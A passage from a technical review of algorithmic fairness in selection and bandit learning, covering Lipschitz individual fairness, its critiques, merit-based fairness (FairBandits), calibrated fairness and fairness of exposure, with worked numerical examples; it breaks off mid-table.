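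A decision maker can also define similarity without asking anyone, by deriving it from their own uncertainty about merit or from how much candidates' likely results overlap, as "smooth fairness" does in bandit problems. Another option, which Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe as a special case of the Lipschitz rule, requires that each person get nearly the same prediction as an imaginary copy who differs only in group membership. This rule avoids judging how similar two real people are, but it prevents the decision maker from correcting a test score for a disadvantage that one group faces.

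### What the rule costs a decision maker that is still learning

Even with an agreed measure, the rule makes learning harder. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study a decision maker that chooses between two actions, such as approving or rejecting a loan, for each person who arrives. The 2018 algorithm compares only candidates in the same round. Here the rule covers everyone who might ever apply:

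|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

The distance is an ordinary one between people's characteristics, and a smaller L makes the rule stricter.

For a bank that already knows how the characteristics affect its profit, Xue and colleagues prove that the best policy uses lotteries only for people within 1/L of the cut-off. Everyone else gets the decision they would have got without the rule. As L grows, the share of people in this zone shrinks in proportion to 1/L, and so does the amount at stake in each decision about them. The average loss per decision is therefore of order 1/L² once L is large enough, so doubling L cuts the loss to about a quarter.

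The rule costs a bank even more if it has to learn which applicants are profitable. Without the rule, the bank needs to find only the dividing line between profitable and unprofitable applicants, and its regret grows like √T over T decisions. Under the rule, it also needs to know how many applicants lie on each side of the line, at every point along it. The bank needs these numbers to decide whether to accept more people from below the line or turn away more from above it, the same choice it faced with P and Q.

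With up to three characteristics, regret still grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. With m characteristics, where m is at least 4, it grows like

T^((m − 2)/(m − 1))

Over a million decisions, √T is 1,000. The formula gives 10,000 for four characteristics and about 215,000 for ten. These figures leave out constants, so they show only how quickly the problem becomes harder. Regret here means the loss compared with the best policy that obeys the rule, so it excludes the loss caused by the rule itself. Xue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate if distance is the sum of the differences in each characteristic.

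One advantage of the lotteries for the bank is that it lends to some people below the cut-off and learns whether they repay, which reduces the problem of selective labels. When characteristics vary continuously, the proposed algorithm needs coin flips only for an initial period and can then follow its current estimates.

Xue and colleagues tested the method by predicting whether people in census records earned more than $50,000, and by predicting employment from records of job seekers. Loosening L from 0.25 to 4 raised accuracy from 74.3 to 76.8 percent for income and from 54.0 to 57.5 percent for employment. These tests are little guide to what would be lost by adopting a morally defensible rule, because nobody received an opportunity and the distance came from statistically compressing the data into three numbers rather than from any judgement about who was similar.

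The policy also changes as the algorithm learns, so identical applicants who arrive at different times can have different chances. Xue and colleagues leave fairness over time to future work. They don't address limited places, because their bank can approve as many people as it likes. An employer with few places has to balance each applicant's chance against everyone else's.

### Fleisher's objections

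A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) uses this example to argue that fairness cannot be defined as similar treatment. In a related example, the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. A defender of this definition could reply that these cases are unjust or bad rather than unfair. Fleisher answers that an able student whom the college rejected could rightly complain of unfairness, and that on one influential view justice is fairness.

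Scarcity weakens these examples. A firm that must fill 70 places cannot reject everyone or lower everyone's chances at once. The closest it can come is a lottery that gives each of the 200 applicants a 35 percent chance. That is unfair only if better applicants have a stronger claim to a place, and we cannot determine whether they do from the principle of treating similar people similarly.

The objection that the rule relies on prior moral judgements is more serious. Fleisher describes two universities that both use race to predict which applicants will succeed. One university's system favours white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to tutoring, so a black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white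 applicant with 1400. Each system satisfies the rule under some similarity measure, so preferring the second university's measure requires a prior view about which uses of race are fair.

This criticism seems right if similar treatment is meant to define fairness. It matters less if the rule is a way to enforce a judgement people have already made. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public so that people could argue about it, and Fleisher accepts that the rule may still be useful for combining judgements about fairness.

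Learning the similarity measure from human judges brings in their biases. Averaging many judgments reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that most of the judges share. Fleisher's best remedy is to check group criteria as well, since these can detect a bias that shows up only in the totals.

Some values may also have no common scale. Suppose an admissions officer cannot choose between a gifted violinist and a gifted mathematician, even after learning that the violinist has slightly better grades. If the two had been exactly equal, the better grades would have decided the choice. Fleisher argues that a single number cannot represent similarity in such cases. A regulator could treat the two as completely different, but the rule would then place no limit on how much their chances could differ, so it would not protect either of them from being treated much worse than the other.

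Fleisher also reports Johnson and Jordan's objection that a similar principle, applied in law, forbids useful sharp limits such as a minimum driving age. The objection also applies to a published pass mark, which applicants can understand and plan for more easily than a sliding scale of lotteries.

### When similar treatment produces parity

How far similar treatment equalises selection rates depends on how different the groups are. The firm in the earlier example has 70 places and 100 applicants from each group. In group A, 60 applicants score 0.8 and 20 score 0.2, while in group B, 10 score 0.8 and 70 score 0.2. The distance between two applicants is defined here as the difference between their scores, regardless of group. The table shows the best policy under each rule.

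| Rule | Chances in A at 0.8 / 0.4 / 0.2 | Chances in B at 0.8 / 0.4 / 0.2 | Places (A / B) | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 100 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% | 60 / 10 | 56 |
| Similar treatment | 70 / 30 / 10% | 70 / 30 / 10% | 50 / 20 | 45.8 |
| Parity by quotas | 58 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 7% | 35 / 35 | 45 |
| Parity, and similar treatment within each group | 54 / 14 / 0% | 85 / 45 / 25% | 35 / 35 | 40.8 |
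| Parity, and similar treatment of everyone | 39 / 19 / 39% | 39 / 19 / 39% | 35 / 35 | 31.9 |

Treating similar applicants similarly moves ten places from group A to group B, even without using group membership, because weaker applicants now have some chance of selection and B has more weaker applicants. The two groups' selection rates still differ by 30 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues prove that this gap cannot exceed the earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is a pile of earth spread along the scale of scores, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. To turn A's pile into B's, half of it has to move from 0.8 to 0.2, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They also prove that some policy reaches this limit, provided no two individuals are more than 1 apart. In this example,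 the firm's best policy reaches it.

Similar treatment therefore guarantees approximate parity only when the groups are already similar under the chosen measure. A stricter measure narrows the gap, and halving every distance would limit it to 15 points. But a stricter measure also pushes the firm towards an equal lottery, which would produce only 31.5 successes.

### When the two conflict

Quotas, or separate cut-offs for each group, treat people differently even when they are identical under the measure. In the third row of the table, an applicant from A who scores 0.4 has no chance of a place, while an applicant from B with the same score is certain to get one. Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. Suppose the predictions favour one group, and the decision maker adjusts them until selection rates match. The adjustment has to depend on group membership, so some prediction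 must lead to different results in different groups. Two people who share that prediction are then treated differently even though they are at distance 0.

If the firm insists on both rules in full, as in the last row of the table, its best policy gives people who score 0.8 the same chance as people who score 0.2, and gives those in the middle a lower chance than either. This policy is barely better than choosing all 70 people at random.

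One compromise is to accept approximate parity. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimising a weighted count of errors while keeping the difference in false negative rates between groups within a small tolerance. This should let the groups' cut-offs be closer together, so fewer people fall between them.

Dwork and colleagues prefer to keep parity and relax similar treatment between the groups. They call this fair affirmative action. Their method matches each member of the disadvantaged group with a mixture of people from the other group, and gives that member the average of those people's chances. It chooses matches that cover the other group evenly and keep the distances short. The method satisfies parity to within a chosen tolerance and treats similar people similarly within each group. It can break the similar-treatment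 rule between groups, but the average breach is no larger than the average distance between the matched people. The fourth row of the table shows a simpler version without the matching. In that version, the firm loses about four more successes than with plain quotas, but its weaker applicants no longer face such abrupt jumps in their chances.

### Binns's case that the conflict is only apparent

The argument for incompatibility assumes that group membership is not a relevant difference between people. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, questions what justifies that assumption. In his opening example, an employer adjusts its model to invite more women to interview, and a rejected man points out that women with very similar qualifications were invited. The man is similar to those women only if gender is left out of the comparison. Justifying why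 gender should be left out when qualifications are not requires a theory of which inequalities are just, which the principle "treat like cases alike" does not provide.

One such theory is luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from bad luck rather than from people's own choices. Binns applies it to college admissions. Suppose an admissions panel concludes that students in one group score 100 points lower on average because of the adversity they face. It can apply a group criterion such as parity, or it can satisfy an individual criterion by treating a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. If the panel instead attributes the gap to free choices, it no longer has this reason to use either quotas or adjusted scores. The two criteria conflict when someone uses one explanation of the gap to defend parity and the other to measure similarity.

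Binns also rejects the idea that only individual fairness treats people as individuals. A model that treats similar people similarly still bases its predictions about applicants on what happened to earlier people with the same features. Treating someone as an individual would mean assessing their whole case afresh, including facts the model cannot record.

This is persuasive in principle, but the two criteria can still conflict when people agree on the cause of a gap. Similar treatment guarantees parity only if the adjustment makes the groups' whole distributions match, which a flat bonus rarely does. If the firm added 0.3 to every score in B, the average scores would be equal, but the earthmover distance would fall only from 0.30 to 0.22. To match the groups more closely, Dwork and colleagues suggest treating the strongest members of one as similar to the strongest members of the other.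 Any adjustment by group also misjudges some people. A student from a rich family in the disadvantaged group gets the 100 points, while a poor student in the other group gets none.

### Methods that pursue both aims

Benítez-Peña and colleagues list 16 works that deal with both kinds of fairness, including Binns's. The most common technique trains a model to minimise

prediction error + λ₁ × (gap between groups) + λ₂ × (inconsistency between similar people)

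where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each aim. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the review finds little guidance on how to choose the weights. Most of the methods also need to know each person's group during training, which real decision makers often do not. The evidence for them is narrow: nine of the 16 works use the same census dataset, and only nine provide public code.

A lottery can sometimes meet both individual and group fairness requirements without weights. Panda, Louis and Nimbhorkar (2024), in *Individual Fairness under Varied Notions of Group Fairness in Bipartite Matching*, consider candidates who rank several organisations, such as pupils applying to schools. Each school limits how many pupils it takes from each group. Individual fairness here means that each pupil has a guaranteed minimum chance of getting one of their top choices, rather than that similar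 pupils are treated similarly. The algorithm produces a lottery over complete assignments that all respect the group limits, so group fairness holds whichever assignment is drawn (ex post), while the individual guarantees apply to pupils' chances before the draw (ex ante).

If each pupil belongs to only one group, the algorithm either meets all the requirements exactly or reports that no lottery can. Overlapping groups make the problem much harder and weaken the guarantees. In one version, if at most g groups apply to any school and every group limit is at least g, pupils are sure of only 1/(2g) of the chance they were promised. With four groups, a promised 80 percent could shrink to 10 percent. In another version the fraction is 1/g, but a school may exceed its limit for a group by up to the largest number of groups that any one pupil belongs to.

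The same idea works for similar treatment in the simplest case, with one firm and two separate groups. A lottery can give every applicant the chances in the fourth row of the table and fill exactly 35 places from each group in every draw.

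## Never favouring the worse candidate while still learning

Every version of the similarity rule needs someone to supply a measure of how alike two people are. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by comparing candidates on merit alone, meaning the average reward the decision maker would get by choosing them. Their rule forbids favouring a worse candidate over a better one, and it applies from the first round, while the algorithm is still learning the merits.

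### The rule and the paradox

The decision maker first picks a small failure probability δ. An algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of candidates i and j:

chance of i > chance of j only if merit of i > merit of j

The rule applies to each candidate's chance of being selected before the draw, given all results so far. Candidates with equal merit must have equal chances. A better candidate may have the same chance as a worse one, but never a lower one. The rule allows selection rates to differ between groups, so a group with fewer creditworthy applicants may get fewer loans.

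Once the merits are known, the rule doesn't reduce performance, because always picking the best candidate satisfies it. But it greatly reduces performance while the merits are being learned, because learning algorithms do well by acting on weak evidence. They shift work towards whoever looks better long before the evidence is conclusive, and some of those shifts favour the worse candidate. A δ-fair algorithm has to keep two candidates' chances equal until it has near-conclusive evidence about which is better.

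### FairBandits

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm for the basic bandit problem, FairBandits, keeps an estimate and a confidence interval for each candidate. All candidates start in an "active set", with intervals from 0 to 1. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the active candidate whose interval has the highest upper end.
2. It links any two active candidates whose intervals overlap. Candidates connected through a series of links form a chain.
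3. It keeps everyone in the same chain as the candidate from step 1 and drops the others permanently.
4. It picks one of the remaining candidates at random, with equal chances, and updates that candidate's estimate and interval.

In round t, the interval of a candidate tried n times extends this far on either side of the estimate:

√( ln(π²t² / 3δ) / 2n )

The formula includes t² because the intervals have to be right in every round at once. It allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²) in round t, and these probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many rounds.

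If all the intervals are right, the algorithm is fair. Anyone it drops has an interval entirely below those of the remaining candidates, and so is truly worse than all of them. The remaining candidates have equal chances, so none is favoured over another.

The rule requires the chains, though they may look overcautious. If the platform cannot yet tell which of A1 and A2 is better, it must give them equal chances. If it also cannot tell which of A2 and B1 is better, it must give those two equal chances. A1 and B1 must then have equal chances too, even if A1 is clearly better.

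This has a large effect in the crowdsourcing example. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the estimates equal the true success rates. After all 1,000 tasks, with 250 for each worker, the intervals are as follows.

| Worker | True success rate | Interval | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.71 to 1.09 | A2 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.41 to 0.79 | A1, B1, B2 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.31 to 0.69 | A2, B2 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0.11 to 0.49 | A2, B1 |

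A1 is still linked to A2, and through A2 to everyone else, so the platform shares all the tasks equally. The expected number of successes is 575, the same as if it had learned nothing. A1 would separate from the others only after about 420 tasks each, or nearly 1,700 in total. Raising δ to 0.5, which means accepting a much higher risk of unfairness, would only reduce this to about 370 tasks each.

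The platform could tell that A1 was better than B2 after about 90 tasks each. If they were the only workers, FairBandits would drop B2 after about 80 tasks each and give A1 the remaining 840, for about 850 expected successes. B2 gets 250 tasks instead of 80 only because A2 and B1 have success rates between theirs. This merit-based rule therefore gives the same amount of work to workers with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and how long the weakest worker keeps getting work depends on who else is on the platform.

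### Why the cost grows with the cube of the number of candidates

With k candidates and T rounds, and δ below 1/√T, the regret of FairBandits is at most of order

√( k³ T ln(Tk/δ) )

After t rounds, each active candidate has had about t/k trials, so the intervals have a width of about √(k/t), ignoring logarithms. A chain can contain up to k of these intervals, so its worst member may be as much as k × √(k/t) below the best. Adding up this loss over T rounds gives √(k³T).

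Without the fairness rule, the best guarantee is of order √(kT), which is smaller by a factor of k. The fair bound becomes useful only after about k³ rounds, compared with about k rounds for an ordinary algorithm. With 100 candidates, that is a million rounds instead of a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms.

No cleverer algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Joseph and colleagues prove it by arranging the candidates' success rates like the rungs of a ladder, from about one third to two thirds. Each candidate's rate is one of two neighbouring rungs, with equal probability, and each candidate shares a possible rung with the next. With ten candidates, the rungs are about 0.033 apart. The argument then runs as follows:

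1. Any two neighbours have exactly equal rates with probability 1/4, so a fair algorithm cannot favour one of them until it has almost ruled this out.
2. The rungs are 1/(3k) apart, and telling them apart takes about k² trials of a candidate, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of trials.
3. Until then, each neighbour must have the same chance as the next, so all k candidates have equal chances.
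4. Each candidate gets one trial in k rounds on average, so k² trials take about k³ rounds.

During those rounds the average success rate is about one half, while the best candidate's is at least two thirds. The decision maker therefore loses about one success every six rounds.

The same lower bound holds for a weaker rule that only requires equal chances for candidates with exactly equal merit. The bound therefore comes from having to treat possible ties equally, and also banning the favouring of worse candidates does not change its order of magnitude. Evenly spaced candidates are an unfavourable case, though. If one candidate is far ahead of all the others, the chain breaks early.

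### Knowing what you know

Employers and banks usually see some facts about each applicant, and the contextual version of the problem includes this information. In every round, one applicant arrives from each of k groups, and each group has its own unknown formula relating an applicant's characteristics to merit. The same evidence, such as an SAT score, can therefore indicate different levels of merit in different groups.

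Whether fair learning is practical here depends on what kind of formula the algorithm has to learn. Joseph and colleagues show this by connecting the problem to the learning framework in Li, Littman and Walsh's *Knows What It Knows* (2008). In this framework, a learner sees one example at a time and must either give a prediction within ε of the truth or abstain. If it abstains, it sees the result, possibly with noise. It may abstain only a limited number of times, and it must almost never make a bad prediction.

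The decision maker can turn such a learner into a fair algorithm by running one for each group. If any learner abstains, the algorithm picks among the k applicants at random. If all of them give predictions, it puts an interval of ±ε around each prediction, forms chains as before and picks from the top chain. A learner that abstains receives a result only if its own applicant is chosen, which happens one time in k. With k learners, the number of random rounds is therefore roughly k² times each learner's limit on abstentions.

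The conversion also works in the other direction. To estimate an applicant's unknown merit, the learner runs the fair algorithm on the applicant paired with each of several imaginary rivals, whose known merits are 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. The algorithm may favour the applicant only over worse rivals, so the point at which its preference switches reveals the applicant's merit to within a small error. If the algorithm gives the applicant and the rival equal chances in two or more of these pairings, the learner abstains. At least one of those rivals differs meaningfully in merit from the applicant, so giving the two equal chances causes regret. An algorithm with low regret can therefore cause only a limited number of abstentions.

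Linear formulas, which add up weighted characteristics, are manageable to learn because d characteristics require only d weights. Once the learner has estimated these weights well, it can predict the merit of applicants it has never seen. The number of abstentions grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, so the fair algorithm's regret is about T^(4/5) × k^(6/5) × d^(3/5) once T is large enough.

Conjunctions are much harder. Suppose an applicant repays a loan only if they meet every condition on a hidden list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. An ordinary algorithm can start by assuming every possible condition is on the list, and cross one off whenever someone who doesn't meet it repays. Each discovery shortens the list, so total regret is at most of order k²d. But the algorithm is unfair while it learns, because it may choose one good applicant and give an equally good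 one no chance.

A fair algorithm has to be sure that an applicant would fail before it can favour someone else. Suppose applicants with the fewest characteristics arrive first, and all of them fail. Each failure rules out only one more possible list of required characteristics, the one that matches that applicant's exactly. With d characteristics there are 2^d possible lists, so finding the right one among 20 characteristics can take more than a million examples. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes this as effectively a brute-force search. The result shows that a simple rule for predicting merit can be very hard to learn fairly, but it depends on the worst possible order of applicants. A bank that sees a random mix of people would usually learn faster.

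### Individuals without groups

The contextual model assumes that exactly one applicant from each group arrives and that the employer must hire exactly one of them, which is odd for a hiring problem. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) drops both assumptions. It uses a single linear formula for everyone and applies the rule to every pair of applicants in a round, so the rule holds however someone later groups them.

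An employer with m places accepts whole chains, starting from the top, until the next chain has more people than there are places left. It then holds a lottery within that chain for the remaining places. If there are two places, one clear leader and three applicants chained together below, the leader is certain of a place and the others each have a one-third chance. An employer with no limit on places needs no lottery, and accepts everyone who is chained to someone who might have positive value.

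When j people are selected in each round, regret grows like dkj√T, ignoring logarithms. The new bound is better than the earlier one even if each of k groups needs its own formula. With four groups and five characteristics, the new bound becomes informative after about 6,400 rounds, compared with 512,000 for the earlier one, ignoring constants and logarithms in both.

Joseph and colleagues also measured how much unfairness an ordinary algorithm causes by simulating 10,000 rounds with ten applicants each. They used a version of the upper confidence bound rule that could accept any number of people. Nearly 400 applicants, about 0.4 percent of the total, were turned away in a round in which a worse applicant got in. They argue that so small a fraction still matters when weighed against the drawbacks of a fair rule, because tolerating it could permit discrimination against an equally small group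 of people.

In a second simulation, with two groups of different sizes, the algorithm treated members of the majority unfairly more often. It gives extra credit for uncertainty, and its estimates for the minority were more uncertain. Exploration can therefore be unfair to the group with more data.

The same paper considers rounds with infinitely many options. If the best option is always ahead of its nearest serious rival by some gap, a fair algorithm can eventually identify it, but its regret grows as the gap shrinks. If the options form a circle, no fair algorithm can ever do better than choosing at random, because each option is too similar to its neighbours to tell apart from them, and the chain of neighbours links every option on the circle. Real applicant pools are finite, but a large pool with closely spaced merits would cause similar difficulties for a long time.

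### Fairness for every possible case, and under attack

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, set a stricter fairness requirement but find a much smaller loss in performance. In their model the candidates stay the same while the tasks vary, as when a platform assigns different kinds of jobs to the same workers. With high probability, the rule must hold in every round for every possible kind of task, including kinds that have not come up yet. This protects workers whose strengths lie in rare tasks.

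For linear formulas, the best achievable regret rises from order ln T to order (ln T)². Over 10,000 tasks, those are about 9 and 85, before constants. A rough calculation explains the extra factor:

1. After t tasks, the platform can be sufficiently sure only about differences in merit larger than about √(ln T / t).
2. If near-ties are rare, the share of tasks with smaller differences is also about √(ln T / t).
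3. The platform must randomise on those tasks, and loses at most about √(ln T / t) on each.
4. The expected loss on task t is therefore about (ln T)/t, which adds up to (ln T)² over T tasks.

Zhang and Wang prove that no policy with the same fairness guarantee can have a lower order of regret. For smooth formulas, which can bend but have no sudden jumps, fairness increases regret by at most logarithmic factors.

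These results don't contradict the k³ bound, because they rest on more favourable assumptions. Tasks arrive at random, near-ties are rare, and every worker is the best by a clear margin at some reasonably common kind of task. The last assumption fails in the four-worker example, where A1 is best at everything. The finding that fairness reduces performance only slightly therefore applies to platforms whose workers have different specialities, not to those where some workers are simply better than others.

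The paper's other main finding is that fair algorithms are easy to manipulate. Sellers or workers may have reasons to fake ratings, and the algorithm relies on those ratings to justify unequal treatment. Suppose FairBandits is choosing between two workers who each succeed 80 percent of the time. If a rival turns one worker's first 33 or so successes into failures, the algorithm will permanently drop that worker after about 80 tasks in total, so no later evidence can correct the mistake.

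The platform would lose nothing after that, because the remaining worker is just as good. Zhang and Wang prove that this can happen with their own algorithm for smooth formulas. When two candidates are equally good at some range of tasks, an attacker can cause unfair treatment in a constant fraction of all rounds with only a small total change to the rewards, while regret stays of the same order. A platform that monitors only its performance might never notice the unfairness. Other small attacks cause both lasting unfairness and large losses.

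Their remedy is to explore for longer and demand stronger evidence before treating candidates differently. The linear version of the protected algorithm stays fair with regret of order (ln T)² + C, where C is the total amount by which an attacker can change the rewards. This order is again the best possible. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and C = 200, this version had much lower regret and made far fewer unfair decisions than the unprotected algorithms.

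The guarantee is less practical than this suggests. The platform must know C in advance, and Zhang and Wang leave the case of an unknown C to future work. The constants are also very large. With four workers, ten weights per worker and rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm as stated adds at least 40,000 rounds of random allocation for each unit of C.

### When a slightly better candidate takes everything

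The rule limits a decision maker while it is uncertain, but very little after that. With 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000, FairBandits would give A2, B1 and B2 about 420 tasks each and A1 the rest, more than 8,700. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object that the rule lets a slightly better candidate be chosen every time and also allows a random choice when one candidate is much better. The four-worker example shows both problems, one after the other.

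Uncertainty does give close rivals some protection. If A2 had a success rate of 0.89, FairBandits would have to give A1 and A2 about 650,000 tasks each to tell them apart, and many platforms would never assign that many. But a platform that already had reliable records could give A2 no tasks from the first day, only because A2 fails one more task in a hundred than A1.

Joseph and colleagues call their rule a minimal guarantee, necessary for fairness but not sufficient, and they do not claim that it corrects for past injustice or biased data. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) instead compares candidates from different groups by their rank within their own group. As a minimum, Joseph and colleagues' rule is hard to fault for a single job, which only one person can have. It is much less adequate for tasks or attention that the decision maker could divide. In *Fairness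 of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) note that showing only the most popular music album could drive almost equally good artists out of business, and they propose giving each candidate a share in proportion to merit.

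## Giving each candidate a share in proportion to merit

Once the evidence is strong enough, Joseph and colleagues' rule lets a platform give every remaining task to a worker who is only slightly better than the next best. Two stricter rules prevent this by setting each candidate's chance of being chosen. Calibrated fairness bases that chance on how often the candidate would produce the best result, and fairness of exposure bases it on the candidate's average result. Under both rules, the decision maker still chooses by lottery after learning everyone's merit.

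### Calibrated fairness

Liu and colleagues define calibrated fairness as follows, with a random choice between candidates who tie:

chance of selecting i = probability that i's result would be the best this time

In their example, one option always yields a reward of 1. The other yields 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise yields nothing. The second option gives the better result 40 percent of the time, so the rule requires choosing it with probability 0.4 and the first option with probability 0.6. Always choosing the first option yields 1 per round, while the split averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92.

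Thompson sampling also matches each candidate's chance of selection to a probability, but it uses the probability that the candidate has the highest average. Its choices become less random as evidence accumulates. The calibrated lottery depends on single results, which keep varying however well the decision maker knows the candidates, so its choices remain random.

Liu and colleagues mainly have hiring in mind, where each arm is a social group and each round brings one applicant from every group. Suppose there are two groups, and the second group's applicant would be the better hire 40 percent of the time. Always hiring from the first group shuts out all of these better applicants, whereas calibrated fairness uses a lottery that gives each of them a 40 percent chance. Weaker applicants from the second group get the same chance, however, because the lottery does not distinguish between individuals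 within a group. The lottery spreads the hiring mistakes over both groups, but it picks the better applicant in only 52 percent of rounds (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60 percent for always hiring from the first group.

Calibrated fairness can even favour a candidate who is worse on average. Suppose the second option gave a reward of 1.1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Its average would be only 0.66, but it would get 60 percent of the choices, which breaks Joseph and colleagues' rule. This cannot happen if every result is either a success or a failure, as on the crowdsourcing platform. There, calibrated fairness gives A1, A2, B1 and B2 about 44, 25, 20 and 11 percent of the tasks, which produces about 679 successes per 1,000 tasks.

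### Smooth fairness

Liu and colleagues combine calibrated fairness with a looser rule, smooth fairness, which adapts Dwork and colleagues' principle of similar treatment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following must hold in every round for every pair of candidates:

difference in chances ≤ ε₁ × distance between their results + ε₂

The distance is the statistical distance between the candidates' possible results. For workers who either succeed or fail, it is the difference in their success rates.

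With ε₁ = 2 and ε₂ = 0, smooth fairness lets the platform give A1 at most 80 percent of the tasks, with the rest going to A2. The rule limits the size of the differences but not their direction, so the platform could also give two thirds of the tasks to B2, the worst worker, and none to A1. For this reason, Liu and colleagues consider the rule too weak on its own. It also places no limit on the choice between the two options in their example, because these never pay the same amount and so are as far apart as possible.

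### Learning to be calibrated

A decision maker cannot be calibrated from the start, because it does not yet know how often each candidate would do best. Liu and colleagues' algorithm first chooses among the candidates with equal probability until it has tried each one a set number of times. It then uses Thompson sampling with one extra step. After drawing a success rate for each candidate, it uses each rate to simulate a single result. It picks the candidate with the best simulated result rather than the highest drawn rate, breaking ties at random.

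Without the initial phase, the algorithm is smoothly fair only relative to the decision maker's current beliefs. The initial phase extends the guarantee to the candidates' true success rates, with ε₁ = 2, but it can be very long. For the four workers, a 95 percent guarantee with ε₂ = 0.2 takes about 890 tasks per worker, or nearly 3,600 in total.

Fairness regret measures how far the algorithm is from being calibrated. It adds up, over all rounds, the amounts by which candidates' chances fall short of what the rule requires. With k candidates and T rounds, it is at most of order

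(kT)^(2/3)

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from a balance between two costs. Estimating the success rates to within ε costs about k²/ε² in the initial phase, and the remaining errors cost about εT afterwards. The total is lowest when the two are roughly equal, which happens when ε is k^(2/3)/T^(1/3).

For four workers and 1,000 tasks, the bound on fairness regret is about 250, ignoring constants. Equal shares would have a regret of only 192, so the bound is of little use until the platform has a few thousand tasks.

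### Fairness of exposure

Wang and colleagues base each candidate's share on their average result. The decision maker chooses a merit function f, which turns a candidate's expected reward into a positive number, and the fair shares are

share of i = f(expected reward of i) / (sum of f over all candidates)

Fairness regret adds up the absolute gaps between candidates' actual chances and their fair shares, which comes to twice the total shortfall. Reward regret compares the decision maker's results with those of the fair policy instead of those of the best candidate. If merit is the success rate, dividing 1,000 tasks equally has a reward regret of 82 and a fairness regret of about 304. Giving all of them to A1 has a fairness regret of about 1,217, but its reward regret is −243 because it earns more than the fair policy.

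Wang and colleagues propose two main algorithms. FairX-TS draws a success rate for each candidate from the posterior distribution, calculates the fair shares as if these rates were true, and uses those shares as the candidates' chances in the next lottery. FairX-UCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's success rate. It searches for the combination of rates within these intervals that would produce the highest reward under fair shares, then uses the fair shares for that combination.

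This search is hard to carry out exactly, and its optimism can hurt weak candidates. Suppose the platform knows the success rates of A1, A2 and B1, but knows only that B2's is between 0.2 and 0.4. If merit is the success rate, FairX-UCB assumes 0.2, because that moves more tasks to the better workers. B2 then gets 9 percent of the tasks instead of 13. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, FairX-UCB earned a particularly high reward, partly because it violated fairness more than FairX-TS did.

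For both algorithms, reward regret grows like √(kT), apart from logarithmic factors, whereas for FairBandits it can grow like √(k³T). Regret is lower here because the algorithms can act on weak evidence. They can do so because a small difference in the evidence leads to only a small difference in shares, and because unfairness is totalled over all rounds instead of being forbidden in each one.

But reward regret leaves out the successes that the platform keeps losing by sharing out the work instead of giving it all to the best candidate. Over 1,000 tasks, proportional shares are still better for the platform, with about 657 expected successes, minus a small loss from learning, compared with 575 for FairBandits, which divides the work equally. Over 10,000 tasks, they are much worse, with at most about 6,570 expected successes compared with about 8,450 for FairBandits, which eventually gives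 A1 nearly all the work.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues turned a biological dataset with 14 categories into a bandit problem. After two million rounds, two ordinary algorithms, the upper confidence bound rule and Thompson sampling, had given virtually all the exposure to one category, although another had only slightly lower merit. The FairX algorithms converged to the fair shares. On click records from Yahoo's news page, all the FairX versions learned to get about as much reward as the fair policy, but changes in readers' interests over time disturbed their fairness regret. A simple version that relied mostly on its current estimates did nearly as well as the more elaborate ones.

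Ordinary algorithms can also make exposure unpredictable. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) points out that creators of online content can face highly volatile traffic as a result. Once proportional shares have settled, the only remaining variation comes from the random draw. With a 39 percent share, A1 would get about 360 to 420 of 1,000 tasks in 19 cases out of 20.

### Why merit must be positive and not too steep

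The guarantee on fairness regret depends on two conditions. Merit must never fall below some positive minimum γ, and it must not rise too steeply, so that a small change in expected reward changes merit by at most L times as much. Fairness regret is then at most of order

L√(kT) / γ

apart from logarithmic factors. Pokhriyal and colleagues keep both conditions when they apply proportional shares within groups.

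The first condition matters because shares depend on ratios. Suppose merit is the success rate, and two workers have rates of 0.001 and 0.003. The second should then get three times as many tasks. But if the platform gives each worker 500 tasks, it should expect fewer than two successes from either, so it can hardly tell which is better. The second condition rules out a similar problem, in which a difference in success rates too small to detect produces a large difference in merit.

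After T rounds, a decision maker cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than 1/√T. Wang and colleagues prove that if the minimum merit can be as low as 1/√T, or the steepness as high as √T, then for some merit functions every algorithm can face a fairness regret of at least 0.015T, which means the unfairness per round does not shrink towards zero as T grows.

### Choosing the merit function

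The merit function determines how much work each person gets, as the crowdsourcing example shows. The table assumes the platform already knows the success rates.

| Rule | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Expected successes in 1,000 tasks |
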